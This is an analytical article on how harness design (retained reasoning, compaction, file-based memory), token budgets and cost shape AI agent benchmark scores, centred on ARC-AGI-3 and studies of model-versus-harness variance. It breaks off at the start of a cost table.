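ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, fills a context window quickly. The model sees each frame as text, in a 64 by 64 grid. At one character per cell, a frame takes 4,096 characters, so a harness that keeps the latest 175,000 characters has room for about 42 frames, while a game can run to several hundred.

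Suppose a model steps on a yellow tile on its tenth move and a door opens for three turns. The model had guessed that the tile would end the level, so it drops that idea and plans to come back for the door. The crudest way to handle a full context window is truncation, which deletes the oldest messages. By move 60, the model can no longer see what opened the door and has to use more moves to find out again.

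If the harness keeps the model's replies, the model can preserve information between steps by writing visible notes in them, such as "yellow tile opens door, 3 turns". But it keeps only what it wrote down, and under truncation it also has to copy each note into a newer reply before the old one is removed.

The hidden reasoning before each reply contains more than the notes do, such as the abandoned guess about the tile and the plan to return. The next call can start from that reasoning if the harness retains it; otherwise the model has to work out the board again after every move. Retained reasoning takes up space, so the context window still fills up eventually. Compaction, which Codex uses, then shortens the history, and the discovery about the door can survive for the whole game in condensed form. In OpenAI's interface, the condensed version is encrypted, according to Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3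 2026* (2026), so developers can't check what it left out.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, launched the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The later levels matter most and combine rules from the earlier ones, so a player who forgets how the game works does badly on them.

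Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and reserves another 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

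min(1.15, h/a)²

Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap on each game stops efficient play on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones. A total of 40% doesn't mean the model finished 40% of the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think, take notes or run programs for as long as its budget allows without losing points.

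The foundation deliberately kept its harness simple and gave the model no tools. The instructions told the model that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a future general intelligence shouldn't need help tailored to the task, and the benchmark shouldn't measure how much human intelligence went into the harness.

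An early experiment supported this. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the plain harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with both. The model could evidently read the grid and play well when given the right strategy, but the strategy didn't work on every new game.

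All the leading models scored below 1% at launch. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the semi-private games, at 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, which the foundation attributed to better reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### From 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game could do so badly on ARC-AGI-3. They looked at the logs and reported the cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

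The company reran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens makes sense, because a model that retains its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work them out again before every move. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

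OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48%, because the human baseline in the formula comes from a better-than-average player. By that estimate, changing the two settings raised the model's score most of the way to the average tester's. But the experiment changed both settings together, and OpenAI published no score for either one alone.

On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%, a little under a threefold improvement. Noqta's post credits the harness with about a fivefold improvement, but it compares 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private games.

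The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. This comparison has the same fault, and the two scores also come from different harnesses. There is no simple way to correct for the difference between the two sets of games, because the launch paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that they are harder.

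### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model on the semi-private games with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "Standard" harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness also uses features designed by OpenAI to retain hidden reasoning between calls and compact the context. Neither gives the model a code interpreter or web access.

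| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Gain in points | Cost, standard (thousands) | Cost, adapter (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50 | $23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38 | $21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48 | $19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41 | $19 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37 | $18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26 | $17 |

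The two scores that people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six effort settings, but they come from different settings. The adapter adds 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort, so the quoted gap of 37 points is about right for max effort and too small for every other setting. The 1.3-point difference between high and max effort with the adapter is not evidence that less reasoning works better, because the foundation runs each test only once.

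With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to none, 34 points above its score at max effort on the standard harness. With reasoning set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to retain, so most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% presumably comes from compaction and from how the adapter handles the history. This is only an inference, since the foundation didn't test the features separately either.

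Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One possible explanation is that with hidden reasoning switched off, the model reasons in its visible replies, which this harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons in hidden tokens, which the harness discards. The foundation doesn't offer an explanation, and some of the difference may be noise because each score comes from a single run.

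Besides scoring better, runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times faster across all the settings. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. At max effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra's notes show what it had to keep track of. In one game, it wrote the controls as "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", which lists the cells to click for shortening one part of a mechanism, rotating it and lengthening another part. At frame 708 of a different game, it recorded its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. A reader of these notes can see what information the model had, but outsiders, including ARC Prize, cannot see the hidden reasoning that the adapter retains.

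### Setting 99.9% against 7.8%

Astra's score of 99.9% spread after its launch, set beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, so the improvement came partly from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the comparison without saying that the harnesses differed. A follow-up TNW article had described Astra as matching humans on the same basis.

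On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. A comparison with better memory for both models would also be useful, but the only published score for Sol with OpenAI's two settings is 38.3%, on the public games. Astra is far ahead in either comparison, so the gain is real, although the mistake exaggerated it.

TNW also reports that the draft OpenAI sent journalists before the launch gave a score of 98.6%, while the live page gave 99.99%. The first figure matches the adapter's result at max effort and the second is close to its result at high effort, so the company may have switched to its best setting. OpenAI had announced Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems people face.

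### Memory kept in files

Claude Opus 5's score rose from about 30% to 99.95% with another kind of memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that saves the current board in one file and logs every move and its result. To plan, the model searches the log, writes and runs programs, and saves a list of actions, up to a fixed limit, for the harness to carry out. Each planning round starts a new agent, so the model has to get most of its knowledge of the game from the files. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts in 25 games.

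Strands Agents doesn't name the set of games, but its count of 25 matches the public set. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another harness, confirms that outsiders can't access the other games for general research. The post compares its score with the official 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games. The 70-point gap therefore combines the effects of different games, the file memory and a set of programming tools, and nobody has published the runs that would separate them.

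A near-perfect score on the public games is weak evidence because anyone who builds a harness can study those games first. The foundation has also released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The Strands post describes its harness as the one its developers use in ordinary products, but the harness borrows code from PRO-LONG, a harness that other researchers had tested on ARC-AGI-3.

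*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, shows how much room for improvement OpenAI's two settings left on the public games. In their harness, GPT-5.6 Sol writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. It scored 95.35%, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 13.3% with the official harness. Part of the score came from rerunning every game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and keeping the better result. Selecting results this way requires a grader, which someone with a new task doesn't have.

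The foundation has also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, and Astra built map readers and route planners for individual games. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

There is better evidence that file memory helps with unfamiliar games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's competition, which tests agents on games the entrants haven't seen. The agent runs without internet access on a single graphics processor. It keeps confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that persist across context windows, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. This result goes against the early finding that custom harnesses fail on new games. But it doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because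 Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together.

### Whose interface is fair?

The foundation wants to test every model through the same minimal interface, so that differences in scores reflect the models and not the engineering around them. OpenAI replies that its models are trained to build on their earlier reasoning, and that a harness that discards this reasoning tests a setup OpenAI's products don't use. It recommends evaluating models with the settings used in ChatGPT and Codex.

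The foundation's comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Its human testers had no tools or preparation, but they did remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning after each action takes that memory away. The model can write notes to make up for this, so the standard score partly measures how well it writes notes for itself, which is a different skill from learning a new game. That skill still matters to a developer who wants to switch between companies' models without relying on any one company's memory features.

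Despite the rule against harnesses, the launch paper also allowed a model to use its own tools behind the company's interface, where outsiders can't see them. It predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up there, and retained reasoning and compaction are ideas of that kind.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score and reported its July result itself, on public games. The foundation largely resolved that concern in September, when it ran tests on games that OpenAI didn't control and found an even larger gain. The original test, which discarded the model's reasoning, may still have been realistic for some developers. OpenAI advises developers to move off its older interface, which suggests that some still use it, and it mentions other outside evaluators whose harnesses dropped the reasoning. The lower score may be closer to what developers on the older interface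 would get.

Comparison between companies is the harder problem for OpenAI's position. If each model runs with its own maker's memory system, a lead of a few points may come from better compaction rather than a better model. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" in his reply to OpenAI. He still ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can switch on, provided that the report gives the settings and the cost. This seems the right line to draw, because it allows retained reasoning and compaction but excludes a harness that comes with a strategy for the games.

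According to The Decoder, the July dispute was partly about whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's model through an older style of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, sending every model the same kind of request would not have given them the same memory.

The foundation decided to publish both scores, each labelled with its harness. In its view, the standard score compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. A customer who will use those features needs the adapter score.

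By December 2026, a different model led on each harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% on the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. But ARC Prize's *Results* has only one ARC-AGI-3 column, where the figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores. Fable 5.2 is listed there at 97.72%, about two points behind GPT-6.2, although it is about 11 points ahead when both use the standard harness.

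## How much of an agent's score comes from its harness

To find out how much of a gap like the one between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the models and how much from the harnesses, researchers can run a crossed experiment. They run every model in every harness on the same tasks and arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each harness. If S(i, j) is the score of model i in harness j, then

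S(i, j) = μ + m(i) + h(j) + r(i, j)

Here μ is the average score over the whole grid. The model effect m(i) is model i's average across the harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect h(j) is harness j's average across the models minus μ. The remainder r(i, j) is what is left of the score after subtracting μ, m(i) and h(j). Some of it is interaction, where a particular model does unusually well or badly in a particular harness, and the rest is noise from run to run.

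The variance of the grid is the average squared distance of its scores from μ, and it splits exactly into three parts:

V(total) = V(model) + V(harness) + V(remainder)

Each part of the variance is the average square of the corresponding effect, in squared percentage points. A large V(harness) does little harm to a comparison of models run on the same harness, because the harness effect raises or lowers all their scores together. A large interaction is worse, because the models' ranking can then depend on which harness the evaluator picks.

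### Three similar models in three different harnesses

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of every combination. The minimal harness keeps the run's whole history in the prompt and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved harness shortens the history, offers only the tools relevant to the task and retries failed calls. The full harness also has the model check its own work at every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. All three allow 50 steps.

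| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The harness averages are 4.9 points below, 0.1 below and 5.1 above the overall average, so V(harness) is 16.7. The model averages are all within a point of the overall average, so V(model) is 0.6. The remainder comes from differences between the actual scores and those predicted from the model and harness averages together. For example, GLM-5.1 in the full harness scored 65.5%, 2.3 points above its predicted score of about 63.2%. Over all nine cells, V(remainder) is 1.8. The total is about 19.0 squared points, of which the harness accounts for 88%, the model for 3% and the remainder for 9%.

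Judging from the logs, the better harnesses seem to have helped by reducing different kinds of failure. With the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps or lost earlier findings in the long history. With the improved harness, the model sometimes submitted a fix that broke other parts of the program, or treated a failed command as useful evidence. The checks in the full harness often caught such mistakes before submission.

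The paper's headline figure is that harness variance is 7.8 times model variance. To get this ratio, Zhang and colleagues divide the average variance across harnesses for each model (18.48) by the average variance across models for each harness (2.37). Both averages include the remainder, so 18.48 is V(harness) plus V(remainder), and 2.37 is V(model) plus V(remainder). Without the remainder, the ratio would be about 30. The ratio is a poor summary because it depends heavily on whether the remainder is included, and even more on which models and harnesses are chosen.

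The team picked these models because they scored within a point of one another on a public coding leaderboard, and designed the harnesses to differ. If the team had added a model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every harness, V(harness) would still be 16.7, but V(model) would rise from 0.6 to 75, so the harness's share of the total would fall from 88% to 18%.

Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and say that the ratio of 7.8 isn't universal. But comparing only similar models almost guarantees that the choice of model will account for a small share of the difference in scores. The more useful result is that the same model solved 8.5 to 13 more tasks out of 100 with the full harness than with the minimal one.

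Noise is the other difficulty. Each cell has 200 attempts, so its standard error is roughly 3 points. Even if all the models were equally good in every harness, independent errors of that size would on average add about 2 squared points to V(model) and 4 to V(remainder). The measured values are smaller, so on this estimate of the noise only the harness effect is clearly real. The two runs of each combination agree to within a point, which suggests less noise. But that agreement is surprisingly close, because going by the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found on 500 tasks, a single run on 100 tasks should have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

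The same doubt applies to the rankings. The team counts a reversal whenever two models swap places between two harnesses, and reports six in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. If chance alone decided the models' order, four or five reversals would be typical.

### Five models on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used models that were much further apart. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses and the plan in advance, then gave five models three attempts at each question in each of three harnesses. In the baseline harness, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls in a single loop. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model plans, acts on the plan and then judges whether the answer is good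 enough. In the planner-executor harness, it writes a plan without using tools and then follows it.

The largest gap was 28 points, on the harder of the two sets of questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the baseline and 84% with planner-actor-rater. A software defect ended 314 attempts by Anthropic's models, all in the two planning harnesses, and the 84% excludes those attempts. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them may inflate the planning harnesses' scores, because the defect occurred after the harness had trimmed old web addresses from the context, which presumably happened most in long runs on difficult questions.

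The baseline also had different tools, with a full web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so the 28 points reflect a change of tools as well as a change of loop. Comparing the two planning harnesses is fairer because their tools are identical. On the harder questions, with the defective attempts left out, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-executor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored three points higher and Opus one point higher, while GPT-5.5 scored four points lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 11 points lower. The effect of the harness therefore depended on the model, and no single harness would have suited all five.

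Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank as Anthropic's models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. Starace concludes that the gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

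The evidence from Anthropic's models is weaker than it looks. Sonnet and Opus each scored about the same in both planning harnesses, so nearly all of their gap is between those harnesses and the baseline, and the difference in tools could explain it. With equal tools, the gaps are 26, 3 and 1 points, as predicted. Gemini is better evidence against a steady decline, because it is a strong model but still had an 11-point gap with equal tools. Starace also departed from the plan by turning off reasoning for every model to save money. With reasoning on, a model might gain less from a harness that makes it plan.

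If defective attempts count as failures, the harness accounts for only 4% of the variance on the harder questions, even though some of these gaps are larger than any in Zhang and colleagues' grid. The models account for 89%, because their averages range from 32% for Haiku to 79% for GPT-5.5. Without Haiku, the harness's share rises to about 17%.

### Four harnesses already in use

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested four existing general-purpose harnesses: OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents. It analysed 52,168 runs on six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. On four of the benchmarks, it ran the same four models in all four harnesses. Splitting the variance of the average scores from these runs as before gives very different shares.

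| Benchmark | Type of task | Model | Harness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Customer services over many turns | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 | Fixing software bugs | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench | Planning with a long context | 9% | 67% | 23% |

Every row uses the same models and harnesses, so the differences between rows come from the tasks. On LOCA-Bench, all four models scored highest with Codex CLI. MiniMax M3 scored 87% with it and at most 24% with any other harness. But on SWE-bench-45, MiniMax M3 scored 31% with Codex CLI and 63% with OpenCode.

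The harness also changes how models rank on SWE-bench-45. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beats MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% with Codex CLI but loses by 32% to 63% with OpenCode. With 180 attempts per model, the five-point lead could be noise. The 31-point deficit is far too large to be noise, so an evaluator who used only Codex CLI would have missed a large difference between the models.

Sometimes a harness lowers the score because the run breaks down before there is anything to grade. The team recorded whether each run ended normally and produced a result the grader could use. On AgentSkillOS, a test of choosing skills and delivering finished work, MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI scored 36 out of 100. It averaged about 95 on the runs that ended properly, but only a little over a third of them did. On VitaBench, nearly all runs ended properly in every harness, which may be why the harness mattered so little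 there.

Scores can differ widely between harnesses even when few runs break down. On ClawMark, which simulates work over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI, 59 in DeepAgents and 70 in OpenCode. Nearly every run in the two low-scoring harnesses ended normally. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, the model said in its reasoning at least once that it would take an action, then didn't take it. Those runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other Pi CLI runs, so the skipped actions can't be the main reason for the low score.

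### Gaps on public leaderboards

Some of the largest gaps between harnesses appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a group based at Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe the leaderboard's first 21,730 runs, in which they compared specialised harnesses, each built for one kind of task, with a generalist harness meant for several. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers.

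*SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the leaderboard's page for the 50-task sample, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised harness and 34% in the generalist one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini scored 50% and 2%. Most of these scores come from a single run, with a standard error of up to about 7 points, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but they are much too large to be noise. The 2% probably reflects a basic incompatibility between o4-mini and the generalist harness, since the model fixed half the bugs in the specialised one.

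Kapoor and colleagues also found that the effect of the harness depended on the model on a web-browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. They discarded their results for τ-bench's airline tasks because the official harness showed the model worked examples, some of which came from the test. They discovered this after spending about $1,000 on runs.

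In a later result on CORE-Bench Hard, changing the harness reversed the order of two Claude models. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a page on the same leaderboard, lists a score of 42% for that model with CORE-Agent, the specialised harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better with a harness using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists that score as 78%. The team declared the benchmark solved after also correcting some grading errors by hand. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent but only 42% with Claude Code. On 45 tasks, the newer model therefore trailed by four tasks with CORE-Agent and led by 16 with Claude Code.

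Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a common harness. Switching to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, so the change of harness made a larger difference than the choice among these models.

Epoch AI found gaps of up to 15 points on the full SWE-bench Verified, smaller than those on the 50-task sample. It says the harness matters most for weaker models. The best models now score too high on this benchmark for a better harness to add 15 points. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the top three at between 96% and 97% in one simple harness, so a better one could add at most four points.

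Very small tests can't reliably measure harness effects of even 20 points. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an identical setup changed its score by 13.3 points, a difference of only two tasks, each worth 6.7 points.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that rankings stayed stable even when the harness changed. The aim was to let leaderboards test new agents on fewer tasks. In one test, Ndzomga excluded all the agents that used a particular harness and used the other agents' results to choose a subset of tasks. Ndzomga then used that subset to predict how the excluded agents would do on the whole benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation between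 the predicted and true order was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The predicted scores were less accurate, explaining 65% of the variance in the true ones.

These two results are compatible, because a harness that adds ten points to every score makes the predicted scores wrong without changing the order. They are also compatible with large interactions between model and harness, because each agent in the ranking is a combination of the two, and an agent that does well on half the tasks will usually do well on all of them. Ndzomga did not move a set of models from one harness to another to see whether their order changed, so the study isn't evidence about whether model rankings stay the same when the harness changes.

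In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested each of six models on short safety questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through each of three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the harnesses each lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

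Map-reduce splits a question among several model calls and combines their replies. When it split a multiple-choice question, it dropped the answer options from most of the pieces, so those calls received an open-ended question. Changing a question from multiple choice to open-ended could by itself move a score by about 5 to 20 points. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras used a harness that gave every call the whole question. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100 both with and without this harness. On open-ended versions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without.

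The change of format therefore probably explains much of the loss under map-reduce, although the follow-up harness also differed in other ways. The small averages also hide large differences in how the harness affects each model. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on sycophancy, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

### The same effects in the same units

Gringras reports that the harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while in Zhang and colleagues' grid it explains 88%. The figures differ mostly because they have different denominators. Gringras's 0.5% is a share of the variation among individual answers, each either safe or unsafe, whereas the 88% is a share of the variation among nine averages.

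Individual results vary much more than averages do. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 58% of attempts succeeded, so the variance of individual results is 0.58 × 0.42 × 100², or about 2,400 squared points. Their V(harness) of 16.7 squared points is 0.7% of that. In Gringras's safety experiment, average effects of 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points give a V(harness) of about 9 squared points. This is about half of Zhang and colleagues' V(harness), and nearly all of it comes from the harness that changed the question.

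The type of task probably explains much of the remaining difference. On a short question, a harness has no long history to manage and no half-finished work to check. But length can't explain all of it, because VitaBench conversations also run to many turns and the harness accounted for only 3% of the variance there. Together, the logs and the Shanghai results suggest that the harness matters most where runs often break off, lose information or end with unchecked work.

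To test this, researchers could run the same models and harnesses on short questions and on long tasks, including some long tasks where runs often break down and some where they rarely do. They would need to choose harnesses in common use, since harnesses designed to be very different inflate V(harness). They would also need enough runs of each combination to separate interaction from noise, and two runs on 100 tasks are too few to do that reliably. Reporting effects in points as well as percentages would make results easier to compare, because adding one weak model or one broken harness can change all the percentages.

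## Budgets: tokens, money and time

Longer reasoning, tool calls, extra attempts and parallel agents all use tokens, money and time, and every evaluator stops at some budget. A score therefore measures success at that budget, and a larger budget might have raised it.

Two models' score curves can cross as the token budget grows. Suppose model A solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks with 1 million tokens per task and gains 2 percentage points each time the budget doubles, while model B solves 30% and gains 5. They are level at about 10 million tokens, and B leads by about 10 points at 100 million. An evaluator who publishes a single score for each model can therefore correctly report either ranking, depending on the budget.

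An evaluator can plot success against budget either by recording when the agent first solves the task in one long run or by starting a fresh run at each budget. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) warns that the two methods agree only if the agent works the same way whatever its budget. An agent that knows its limit may start differently when it has a larger budget, as a person might with a week instead of a day.

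### Agents with larger token budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several of these curves. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, using compaction to keep long runs going. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. A run under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

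*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this AISI work to other subjects. The researchers gave six models far more tokens than most published tests allow and measured the average gain beyond the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
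| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, are weak evidence about whether tokens matter there, because the budget less than doubled. The usual budgets in those rows are also at the top of a wide range. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro have allowed between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a 625-fold increase in the budget produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems, so it equals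 between one and two problems.

These curves also include some of the benefit of an answer key. Agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was right, whether or not the agent was told it was right. A curve drawn this way can't fall, even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the team counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. Under other scoring rules, more spending can lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

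The same token budget can also be used for one long run or several short ones. With 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, a single run solved 65.7% of tasks on average, while a set of ten 1-million-token runs had a 72.0% chance of including a success. With less than about 5 million tokens in total, the single run did better because the short runs ended before making meaningful progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs were already ahead at 219,000 tokens. Both comparisons assume that someone can pick out the successful run.

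A budget can change how fast AI appears to improve. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts them off first. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

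In another analysis, AISI deliberately kept the 2.5-million-token cap because without it the models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The cap is a sensible way to tell strong models apart on a test that has become too easy. But the resulting horizon applies only under that cap, and it understates the length of task the models can complete with more tokens.

### The cost of a success

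Someone who can retry until an attempt works may care less about the success rate than about the total bill:

cost per success = (price per attempt + price of checking) / success rate

Suppose agent A costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, while agent B costs $1 and succeeds 8% of the time. On average, A needs two attempts to succeed and B needs 12.5.

| Price of checking one attempt | Agent A | Agent B |
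|---|---|---|
| Free | $20 | $12.50 |
| $0.71 | about $21.40 | about $21.40 |
| $3 | $26 | $50 |

B, the cheaper agent, is the better buy when a free automatic test can check its work. But if a person paid $60 an hour spends three minutes reviewing each attempt, each review costs $3. B then costs almost twice as much as A, because the reviewer has to read an average of 12.5 attempts to find one that works.

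The formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, which is wrong for an agent that solves the same 8% of tasks every time. METR describes a version without the checking cost, called cost-of-pass, which treats each problem separately for this reason.

The cap on each attempt also changes the cost per success. In tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, the cost per success on hard tasks fell and then rose as the cap increased. Almost no attempts succeed under a very low cap, while a very high cap leaves the evaluator paying for runs that continue long after the agent has made a mistake it can't recover from.

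*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of 15 models on 77 long tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis program or reconstructing software from examples of its output. Each model had one run of up to three hours per task. In the table, a task counts as solved if the agent earned at least 95% of the marks, and the last column gives the total cost divided by the number of solved tasks.

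| Model | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
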